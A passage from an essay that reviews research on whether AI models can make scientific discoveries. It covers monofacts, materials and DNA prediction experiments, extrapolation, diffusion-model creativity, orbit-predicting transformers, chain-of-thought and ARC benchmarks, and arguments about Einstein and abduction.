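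So the monofacts that lead to hallucination also allow for discovery. When many things appear only once in a collection, its source probably contains others that the collection lacks, and a good predictor of that source will give more probability to things outside the collection.

However, the bounds are far apart. Doubling the monofact rate in the example doubles both bounds, to 0.024 and 0.20, and the new range overlaps most of the old one. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that more monofacts bring more discoveries. They do so only if leakage stays about the same and the model chooses equally well among frontier statements.

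A Popperian should not mind that most of a model's new statements are false, but somebody has to find the true ones. At the lower bound in the example, a person would have to check about 17 new statements to find each true one.

Reducing hallucination doesn't always make a model less inventive. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) compared methods for reducing hallucination and found that some increased divergent creativity, the ability to come up with many different ideas, while others decreased it. The methods had little effect on convergent creativity, the ability to arrive at a single good answer.

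### Predicting materials and DNA edits

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their theory by training two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on data with different monofact rates. In the first task, a model had to give a material's exact formula from a list of chemical elements, some of the material's properties, and the geometry of its crystal with the identities of the atoms removed. In one training example, the elements are iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, and the answer is MnFe3Sb2(PO4)6.

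The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, more than a year after the models' knowledge ended. A monofact here was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, would count as two occurrences of the combination of hydrogen and oxygen. The team built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each model trained on 10,000 examples, then on 4,000 more that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which had seen the answers.

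Success rose with the monofact rate for both models, after both stages of training, and whether they had one attempt or sixteen. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b after the second stage, when at least one of sixteen attempts had to match the formula exactly:

| Monofact rate | With crystal geometry | Without crystal geometry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 27.8% | 20.6% |

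The second task used 200-base stretches of human DNA that influence how active a gene is. The model received a sequence and the changes in activity that an edit had caused in three types of human cell, and had to name the exact edit, including its position and the new bases. A training sequence counted as a monofact if no other sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. The models trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 with reasoning. Success again rose with the monofact rate in every setting.

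The pattern is consistent, but most of the models' success doesn't depend on monofacts. With none in the training set, gpt-oss-20b still found 21.3% of the new materials, and raising the monofact rate to 1 added only 6.5 percentage points. If calibration were perfect, the theory's upper bound at a rate of zero would be close to zero. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the models had already learned a lot of chemistry before the experiment. Another is that the monofact rate is based on statements in the theory but on combinations of elements in the experiment, so a training set with a rate of zero can still contain many formulas that occur only once.

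Calling these answers discoveries is also generous, because other people had already described each material and the model received much of their description. A chemist looking for a new material may know what properties she wants, but she doesn't usually know exactly where the atoms will be. The results without the geometry are therefore more relevant, and they show almost the same gain (6.7 points). The test was too strict in one respect, because it counted a different formula as a failure even if it met all the requirements.

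### Other explanations for the gain

Training sets with more monofacts may be more varied, but that can't fully explain why success rises with the monofact rate. Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of different combinations fixed by drawing 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements every time. At a monofact rate of 0, each combination appeared twice. At a rate of 0.4, 4,000 of them appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Success still rose with the monofact rate.

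Calibration affected the results roughly as the theory predicts. In the main experiments, each model went through its training examples once, and its calibration error and leakage stayed about the same at every monofact rate. When gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage examples three or five times, its calibration error grew with the monofact rate and the advantage of monofacts disappeared. Giving the model more time to reason raised its overall success but didn't remove the effect of monofacts.

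Monofacts from DNA data helped models with materials only when the training data also included materials. In models trained on both, success on materials generally increased with the monofact rate of the DNA data, though not at every step. Models trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate made no difference. Rare examples therefore did not give the models a general ability to make discoveries.

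On new examples from the same 2024 database, a higher monofact rate brought more discoveries and more hallucinated falsehoods, as the theory predicts. On the materials from 2025, where between 98% and 99% of the models' answers were new at every monofact rate, a higher rate brought more discoveries but fewer falsehoods.

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that the 2025 materials differ too much from the training data. By one measure, based on how often each element occurs, they differ 13 times as much as the new examples from 2024 do. The paper's theorems apply to data from the same distribution as the training data, so they may not hold for the 2025 materials. The theory therefore covers the 2025 test least, although that test is the closest to real discovery. The test's results are still encouraging, because they show that discoveries can increase without a matching increase in errors.

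### A fixed list of statements

Uzunoglu and colleagues also consider grander discoveries, such as Kekulé's dream of the snake and a thought experiment of Einstein's, and argue that discoveries often come from abduction. But their mathematics begins with a finite set of possible statements, each with a fixed meaning, so it covers only the choice among available candidates. Among the meanings of novelty in the first section, the theory is about new facts.

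In the materials experiment, the possible statements are chemical formulas. A model can write a formula that nobody has recorded and turn out to be right. But no formula explains why some combinations of elements form stable compounds and others don't. To explain that, chemists needed ideas such as the electron, which even a longer list of formulas would not have contained.

One could instead put every text of up to a million tokens on the list. The list would still be finite, and some of its texts would explain general relativity. Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory would then need a probability that each text is true, given the data available at the time. It could handle the discovery of Neptune, which required no new concept. But in 1900, a text that described gravity as the curvature of spacetime would have looked to most physicists like many other mistaken theories. Einstein's arguments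 changed that before the eclipse observations of 1919 supported him. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory, the data alone determine which statements are on the frontier, so a new argument can't put a statement there.

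## How do models behave on problems unlike those they were trained on?

The materials added to the database in 2025 differed a great deal from the older ones, yet models trained on the older ones found some of the new formulas. The common reply to such results, that the models only interpolate (roughly, fill in the gaps between examples they have seen), is false under the usual definition of interpolation.

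### Inside and outside the data

Suppose a doctor has recorded the heights and shoe sizes of 999 people, all between 150 and 200 centimetres tall. If she uses these records to guess a new patient's shoe size, she is interpolating if the patient is 170 centimetres tall and extrapolating if the patient is 215 centimetres tall. If she has also recorded weights, she can plot each person's height and weight as a point on paper and stretch a rubber band around all the points. The area inside the band is the *convex hull* of her data. A very tall and very light patient may be within the recorded range on both measurements and still fall outside the band.

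The same definition works with any number of measurements. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training examples and extrapolation as prediction outside it. In a footnote, the paper's authors express some surprise that they could find no earlier definition in the machine learning literature.

Now suppose the doctor takes 1,000 unrelated measurements of each person. The new patient has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being the highest or lowest of the 1,000 people on any one measurement. The chance that he stays within the old range on every measurement is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. The chance that he lies inside the hull is lower still, because someone can be within every range and still be outside the hull.

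Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that classifying images takes extrapolation even when each image is condensed to 64 numbers, although the new images don't lie very far outside the convex hull of the training data. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when there are more dimensions than training examples, a new point almost never lies inside the hull, so there is no use in checking whether it does.

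This does little to support the models' defenders, because a second photograph of the same cat also lies outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. A more useful question is whether the training distribution contains problems of the same *kind*. The answer depends on how we sort problems into kinds, so experimenters have to specify what they held back, and they can be sure they held it back only if they control the training data. Many experiments on this question therefore use small models and artificial data, which makes the results easy to interpret but hard to apply to Claude or ChatGPT.

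### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) claims to have found a limit that no language model can cross. It defines a task as beyond the horizon if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or information that postdates the training data.

Kimuya and colleagues experimented with a short circuit containing diodes, components that limit the voltage. A language model wrote a program to generate the measurements, once given only the circuit's basic values and once given the full experimental procedure. The researchers compared both sets of numbers with measurements from a real circuit.

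The generated data were too consistent. In the real experiment, voltage and current have independent measurement errors, so the readings never fit together perfectly, and the typical mismatch was 0.0058 ohms. In the generated data it was about 5 × 10^(−17) ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error. The detailed instructions didn't help, as all the voltages generated with them stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes hardly matter, so the data didn't show the behaviour the experiment was about.

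This is a useful warning about fabricated data, and it gives journals a way to catch some of it, but it is weak evidence about discovery. A physicist asked to write down an experiment's readings without running it would also have to make them up, and a program that omits measurement errors can be fixed with a line or two of code. Kimuya and colleagues nevertheless infer from one circuit that the limit is inherent in the architecture of language models.

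A worse problem with the definition is that nearly every task with many dimensions lies outside the convex hull of the training data, including recognizing a new photograph, which models do well. The leading AI companies don't publish their training data, so nobody outside them could calculate the hull. People, like models, also lack information about events that haven't happened yet.

### New pictures from old patches

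With small image generators, researchers can say quite exactly where the novelty comes from. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. A network that did this perfectly would estimate which training picture a noisy picture came from, and move it towards that one. If *d(i)* is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture *i*, and σ² is the variance of the noise, then (leaving out a scaling factor) its belief in picture *i* is

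exp(−d(i)²/2σ²) / Σ exp(−d(j)²/2σ²)

Suppose two training pictures are at squared distances of 10 and 12 from the noisy picture. With a lot of noise (σ² = 10), the network gives them probabilities of about 52% and 48%. With little noise (σ² = 0.1), it gives the nearer one more than 99.99%. As the program removes the noise, the probability therefore concentrates on one picture, which the program reproduces exactly.

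A diffusion model that fully met its training objective could only copy its training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, therefore conclude that any originality must come from the network's failure to meet that objective. They trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks. The network computes each pixel only from the pixels near it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Different parts of a new picture can therefore match patches from different training pictures, and from different places in them. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

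Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the theory allows every black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. A picture 32 pixels wide has sixteen two-pixel bands, each of which can be black or white, so the two training pictures yield at least 2^16 = 65,536 allowed pictures, nearly all of them new.

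To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained small networks from scratch on handwritten digits, clothes, faces and tiny photographs. They measured how large a neighbourhood each network used, put that number into their formulas, and started the theory and the network from the same random noise. The theory typically accounted for between 89% and 96% of the variation in the network's pictures, depending on the network and the data. It even reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which occur because late in the process each part of the picture responds only to pixels a few steps away, so there is no check on the total number of legs.

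Most modern image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For a public model with attention, the theory's figure fell to about 77%, still well above the 48% for a theory in which the model only copies. Kamb and Ganguli suspect that attention forms coherent objects from the mosaic, but they have no theory of how.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) doubt that local windows are the full explanation. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version produced new and fairly realistic faces. Adding a layer of downsampling, which widens the window, produced mostly copies, and removing one produced badly distorted faces. But two other changes also altered the results a lot without changing the window. A network with fewer channels made blurry faces,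 and one that treated the picture's edges differently no longer put things in the right places. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the biases of its architecture suit the data.

Rearranging patches is a very literal form of Boden's combinational creativity, and it doesn't involve explaining anything. The result still counts against a simple argument, natural to many critics, that a system trained to reproduce its data can only give the data back. The objective here rewards copying, but the system produces something new because of a bias that engineers built in for other reasons.

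### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits takes the same step. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on the positions of planets at regular intervals in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters, about as many as a small language model from 2019. Like Kepler's laws, it predicted new orbits accurately, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

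Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, which was to give the force on a planet. A network that already worked with something like forces should learn this from a few examples. But after it had seen 1% of the forces in our own solar system, its other answers were poor. The team also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its answers. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. One of them was

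F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't depend on the distance at all. As a control, the team gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. In that case the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly have learned the mass from positions. The team therefore included a couple of force values from every test system in the training examples. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be inferred from the bodies' motions, and the formula was wrong again.

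The same thing happened with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal moves. When the team trained one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the legal next moves right. Different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that only has to predict moves doesn't have to distinguish between them. Similarly, a reader of the detective novel could learn to name the murderer without working out how he got into the house.

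In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the researchers asked whether AI models have made the leap from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they can or will. The researchers also tried a small version of the test on three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training data, so they had the concept they needed but failed to identify it as the explanation for the numbers.

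### Which explanation does prediction favour?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the orbit network failed for reasons that have little to do with physics. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were neighbours, and even after 20 billion tokens it had learned only a rough map of space. It therefore couldn't measure distances well enough to find a law that depends on them.

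So Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers from scratch on simpler simulated orbits, with plain numbers as input. They added noise to the training positions so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could see, and checked whether they could read off physical quantities from its internal activity with a simple linear formula:

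| Past positions visible | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network fits an ellipse and continues it, like Kepler. With two, it works out the force, like Newton. The reason is that Newton's theory gives the next position from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

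The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To do better than that, a network given only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass.

This is a good answer to anyone who took the earlier result to show that transformers can't represent forces, but it gives less support to the view that prediction leads to explanation by itself. The networks that saw more positions predicted better, because noise in a few points has little effect on an ellipse fitted to many. Training for accuracy would therefore have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. They acknowledge the second point, and say that an independent AI physicist would need some further mechanism to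 search its own activity for simple laws and write them down.

Newton's theory is better than Kepler's because it has more reach, in Deutsch's sense, since it also covers cannonballs and tides. Neither team's training data included either, so training didn't reward a network for finding an idea that would cover them too. A network trained on orbits, tides and cannonballs together might have more reason to favour a theory based on forces, as the scaling argument would predict, but these experiments don't test that.

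### Reasoning step by step

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether this works on problems outside the training distribution. They used two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

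The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and to write down the string in between. They got everything right on combinations they had seen in training. Models trained on three of the four possible combinations were then tested on the fourth, moving a letter twice. They wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but almost always got the final string wrong, so only 0.01% of their answers were completely correct. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

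Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1, then, apart from a term that shrinks with more data,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2 × B × Δ

This is only an upper limit, so it allows a large error when the distributions differ a lot but doesn't predict one. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, so any result would satisfy it.

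The letter test is also harsher than it looks. Moving each letter 13 places twice brings it back to where it started, and the two mixed combinations give the same result as each other. The models therefore saw only two overall effects in training, neither of which was the one in the test. They had also never seen any other text. A person who had only ever seen three exercises might also fail to recognize them as examples of a general method.

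The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and size made little difference. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they further trained two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the letter problems. But the models quickly learned the missing combination when about 0.015% of the further training examples showed it. That supports the view that training data determine what a model can do, and it also suggests that the gap between the old skill and the new one was small.

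### Harder, combined and unconventional problems

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematics test based on a version of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Its problems are generated by programs and fall into 40 families. In the exploratory part, a model is trained on easy problems and then tested on harder ones of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure instead of an eight-sided one. In the compositional part, it is trained on two skills separately and then tested on problems that require both. In the transformative part, the method it learned in training becomes too laborious to be practical, and it has to find another.

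One of the transformative problems is to count the words of length *n* that can be made from *n* − 1 copies each of the letters a, b and c. In training, the model solved small cases by listing the possibilities. A better method is to count all 3^n words as if the letters were unlimited, then subtract the three that use a single letter *n* times. For *n* = 5, the answer is 243 − 3 = 240.

The team used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems at a time. Training helped with exploration in some areas. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points on familiar levels and by 53 on harder ones. On combination problems, which needed two skills together, the model usually gained little or nothing, even though it improved a lot at each skill separately. On most transformative problems, accuracy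 stayed near zero. On one, it started at 70% and fell by 30 points after training, apparently because practice had entrenched the wrong method.

These results show what narrow practice does to a small model. They don't test Boden's transformational creativity, despite the name. Counting too much and subtracting the excess is a standard textbook trick in combinatorics, so a model needs to recall it at the right moment but doesn't have to change the rules of mathematics. The leading models in the study, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, took only a different test, in which problems of a given type became steadily more complex. Their accuracy fell towards zero. On one type of problem, DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts contained less calculation and more guessing as the problems grew, although its calculations were mostly right. All of these models are much weaker than the leading models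 of late 2026.

A follow-up a few months later revised part of this account. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that no model could have been trained on. They invented a programming language for Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of new puzzles, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, never succeeded in 128 attempts.

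Ordinary reinforcement learning can't start without any successes, so the team first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After this stage, the model succeeded on fewer than 1% of its attempts. The team then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and by the end the model solved all the test puzzles.

This is hard to describe as drawing out an ability the model already had. If the model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000. A sceptic can still argue that the model already had the ingredients, and that people supplied the partial credit that led it to them. The training method also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never began to improve.

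The follow-up also had the model write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising skills such as rotating containers and moving containers separately, it solved 60 to 70% of the problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before. Combining skills had mostly failed in *OMEGA*. The researchers attribute the difference to pieces of code fitting together more easily than mathematical strategies do, but the model was also newer, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The model's success rate again stayed near zero on the transformative problems, which involved special starting positions that make the motion repeat perfectly. A sufficiently accurate simulation should handle those positions too, so this part may have tested numerical precision as much as originality.

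### Working out a rule from a few examples

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, or continue a pattern behind an obstacle. Because puzzles have different rules, remembering old answers doesn't help much.

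Language models did badly on the original version of the ARC benchmark for five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. It had trained on similar public puzzles, though not on the test puzzles. Chollet and his colleagues have since made a second version, whose puzzles often combine several rules, and a third, which consists of small games without instructions, so the player also has to discover the goal.

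These puzzles are closer to what Popperians care about than orbits or rearranged letters are. The solver gets no list of possible rules, so it has to guess one, check it against the examples, and drop it if it doesn't fit. o3 solved most of the original puzzles, which critics have to explain if they think language models can't form a hypothesis that nobody has listed for them. But each puzzle's designer already knew its rule and built it from ideas that practically everyone has, such as shapes, counting and symmetry, so a model could solve every puzzle without needing an idea that was new to the designer.

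## Is inventing new starting assumptions an ability that language models lack?

To solve an ARC puzzle, a model has to guess a rule built from ideas that nearly everyone has. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, began with assumptions that few physicists of the time would have considered. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) uses this example to argue that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing such assumptions. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worked on AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, so he doesn't doubt machine reasoning in general.

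### Einstein's cycle

In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew scientific discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from sense experience to axioms, the starting assumptions of a theory, then uses logic to derive particular predictions from them and compares these with experience. Einstein insisted that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms.

Zahavy matches the parts of this cycle to Peirce's three kinds of inference. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He finds it plausible that a model could derive general relativity if someone gave it the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. But he argues that it couldn't come up with those assumptions itself, because there were hardly any data for induction to generalise from, and deduction needs axioms to start with. The assumptions would have to come from abduction,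 for which he says language models have no mechanism.

Deutsch similarly argues that theories don't come from data, but he thinks models can't invent them because we don't know how people create knowledge. Zahavy thinks it is because the models lack contact with a physical world, which could be a simulated one.

### Eight years of work

Mass has two roles in Newton's physics. An object's inertial mass determines how strongly it resists being accelerated, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Its acceleration when it falls is therefore

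a = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g

where g is the strength of gravity. All objects fall at the same rate if the two masses are always equal. Newton confirmed this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time experimenters had confirmed it to one part in a billion. Newton's theory gave no reason for it.

In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity and anything he lets go of floats beside him. Conversely, if a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating steadily through empty space lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, at least within a small region, which is known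 as the equivalence principle.

The principle was far from a finished theory. Einstein used it to predict how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and got half the right value. Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a science and reasoning team at Google DeepMind, told Patel that a German expedition went to the Crimea to measure the bending during the 1914 eclipse, but the First World War broke out and the Russians arrested the astronomers. If they had succeeded, they would probably have refuted Einstein's prediction.

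In 1912 Einstein realised he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. Within a year they had nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein published a worse set and spent two years defending it. He presented the final equations on 25 November 1915.

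Zahavy describes Einstein's work between 1913 and 1915 as mostly deduction, a laborious search of the kind computers are good at. But he also says that the 1913 theory failed because its axioms were wrong, and that Einstein repaired it by changing them. If a computer could have done that work, it could have revised axioms as well as drawn conclusions from them. Zahavy's case therefore depends mainly on Einstein's 1907 thought.

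### Was there no error signal?

Zahavy argues against the view that discovery means compression, or finding shorter descriptions of the data, which he associates with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. On that view, discovery requires data that the current theory describes badly. In 1907 the only known example was the extra shift in Mercury's orbit, which was so slow that it would take three million years to turn the orbit around once. Astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet near the Sun, which they called Vulcan.

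According to Zahavy, a program that minimises prediction error would have found an error close to zero, with "no gradient" to push it towards a new theory of space and time. He argues that it would have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan instead of switching to curved geometry, because curved geometry makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. He also cites a neural network from Vafa and colleagues that predicted orbits well without finding Newton's law.

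Vulcan was a sensible guess, since the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune. Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, made this point in April 2026, when Patel asked him whether gradient descent, the training procedure that lowers a network's loss in small steps, could have discovered general relativity. Nielsen said that nobody could have known in advance that a new planet would explain Uranus's orbit but that Mercury's would require a new theory. He also cited the Pioneer spacecraft, which physicists noticed in the 1990s were not quite where they should be. Some wondered whether general relativity was wrong, but the accepted explanation is that the spacecraft radiated slightly more heat in one direction. Nielsen roughly estimated that 99.9% of such anomalies have a mundane explanation like this, so a program that rebuilt physics after every anomaly would nearly always be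 wrong.

Patel doubted that gradient descent could invent new starting assumptions. He imagined a network trained in 1500 on the positions of the planets. It would keep adding epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to describe the planets' paths around the Earth. Putting the Sun at the centre would not have lowered the network's error because, as Patel points out in *Terence Tao*, Copernicus's circular orbits predicted less accurately than Ptolemy's system. Nielsen suggested starting from the complicated model and forcing it to produce simpler and simpler versions of itself. Patel agreed that this might remove some epicycles, but he didn't expect it to swap the Earth and the Sun.

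Nielsen thought Einstein's search was instead driven by a contradiction between special relativity and Newton's theory of gravity, which Nielsen calls the "forcing function" behind the new theory. According to special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly. In Brown's example, if someone shook the Sun, the Earth's motion would change at once rather than eight minutes later, so gravity could carry messages faster than light. Yet both theories fitted nearly all the measurements.

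Zahavy partly concedes this. He agrees that a conceptual clash started the search, and he thinks an AI could plausibly find such a contradiction, much as a program finds a bug in code. He replies that finding an error is not the same as fixing it. That's true, but his point about the missing gradient applies to a program that fits formulas to observations. A language model that has read about both theories can notice that they conflict without any change to its parameters. The shortage of anomalies in 1907 explains why nobody could have found general relativity by fitting curves, but it doesn't show that a model reasoning about the physics of the day would have had no clues to work from.

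Fixing the contradiction was much harder. Electric forces follow an inverse-square law like Newton's, and Maxwell's equations had already reconciled that law with the light-speed limit. Zahavy regards copying Maxwell's approach for gravity as a deductive task. But Brown points out that a direct copy gives the wrong answer, because like charges repel, so masses would repel too. The contradiction also has more than one solution. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that respected the light-speed limit but predicted that gravity doesn't bend light, and measurements later ruled it out.

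Brown thinks the decisive clue was the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Newton's theory assumed this equality and made correct predictions with it, but didn't explain it. Minimising prediction error alone would not direct a program to such a gap, but a search for unexplained coincidences might have turned up this one, which had been in physics books for two centuries.

### Did Einstein need a body?

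Zahavy explains Einstein's happiest thought as manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by "thinking by doing", with real objects or mental models. In Zahavy's account, Einstein first imagined what an observer would feel and then inferred an explanation for it.

Zahavy says that ARC puzzles already test the second stage. The solver has to make an abductive leap because the puzzles give too few examples for induction and no instructions for deduction. But OpenAI's o3 solved most of the original puzzles in 2024. If those puzzles require abduction, language models can do it, and his remaining claim is that they lack the physical sensations that Einstein started from.

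Brown shows that one can reach the same idea without those sensations. If you swing a bucket of water over your head fast enough, the water stays in. From the point of view of someone riding in the bucket, a centrifugal force holds the water against the bottom:

F = inertial mass × speed² / radius

This force depends on inertial mass because it comes from the water's own tendency to continue in a straight line. All forces of this type are proportional to inertial mass. Gravity is too, so perhaps it is one of them. In that case, a falling stone is moving in a straight line and a person sitting in a chair is not, so we must have been wrong about what a straight line is. This leads to curved spacetime.

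The argument compares formulas and doesn't require anyone to imagine falling, but Brown already knew the result. The physicist Richard Feynman also knew the result in advance when he arrived at Einstein's equations by combining special relativity with quantum theory and assuming that a certain type of particle carries gravity. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports Feynman's route from a public reply to Zahavy. These reconstructions show that other routes exist, but not that anyone in 1907 would have found them.

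Having a body isn't sufficient either. Everyone who has jumped off a wall has briefly felt the weightlessness Einstein described, but for thousands of years nobody drew his conclusion. He had also never been in an elevator in deep space, so he had to use physics he already knew to work out what the physicist inside would see.

In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) argues that bodily interaction is one way to arrive at a hypothesis but isn't always necessary. A good diagram or a change of coordinates can also reveal a structure that was hard to see. Farmer focuses on "identity abduction", which means proposing that two apparently different structures are the same and stating which parts correspond. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an example.

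Farmer's evidence is a single episode. A language model that could read images received a figure from a model of gravitational memory, the lasting change that a gravitational wave leaves behind. The language model proposed and then verified that the mathematics at the centre of the figure is equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies. If the episode is genuine, it refutes the claim that a machine without a body can *never* make such an inference. Farmer doesn't claim that it shows a general ability, and proposes a blinded test of how often models can do this. The episode only partly answers Zahavy, because Farmer argues against the view that abduction requires continuous physical interaction, and Zahavy would accept a simulation.

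### Would a simulated world help?

Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems world models, which are networks that simulate an environment. He prefers interactive ones like Google DeepMind's Genie, in which a user or an AI can act and see what happens. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, the AI would need to be able to cut the elevator's cable. He does not think video generators are enough, since they show an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in their training videos.

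Suppose an AI drops an elevator in a perfect simulation of Newton's physics. Everything inside floats. If the AI then accelerates the elevator through empty space, everything falls to the floor at the same rate. Newton's theory predicts both results, so the AI has learned nothing that a Newtonian couldn't have calculated. Einstein went further and concluded that an accelerating elevator is like one at rest in a uniform gravitational field in *all* respects, including the behaviour of light and clocks, and he built a theory on that. A simulation of Newton's physics can't confirm this, and a simulator that learned from ordinary videos would have little basis for predicting how light behaves in an accelerating elevator.

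Zahavy himself describes the bottleneck as translating a simulation into axioms. A better simulator gives a system more to translate, but the system still needs a way to translate it. Interactive worlds may well help models learn ordinary physics and might make coincidences easier to notice, but there is no evidence yet that they lead to new axioms.

### The exception for mathematics

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks that mathematicians also need to jump, but that their simulations take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems" and may serve goals such as generality.

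This exception weakens Zahavy's general claim considerably. A language model can explore formal systems, for example by writing down a definition and using a proof checker to see what follows from it. If such exploration can replace bodily experience, his argument doesn't rule out a model making a jump in mathematics. The exception is also hard to limit to mathematics, because much of theoretical physics consists of exploring formal systems.

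Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, starts from Zahavy's remark about mathematics and questions whether there is a single ability to jump. Gangloff distinguishes four ways in which mathematicians have created new concepts:

- They turn an existing practice into a mathematical object. Alan Turing did this in 1936 with the work of a clerk who calculates by following rules.
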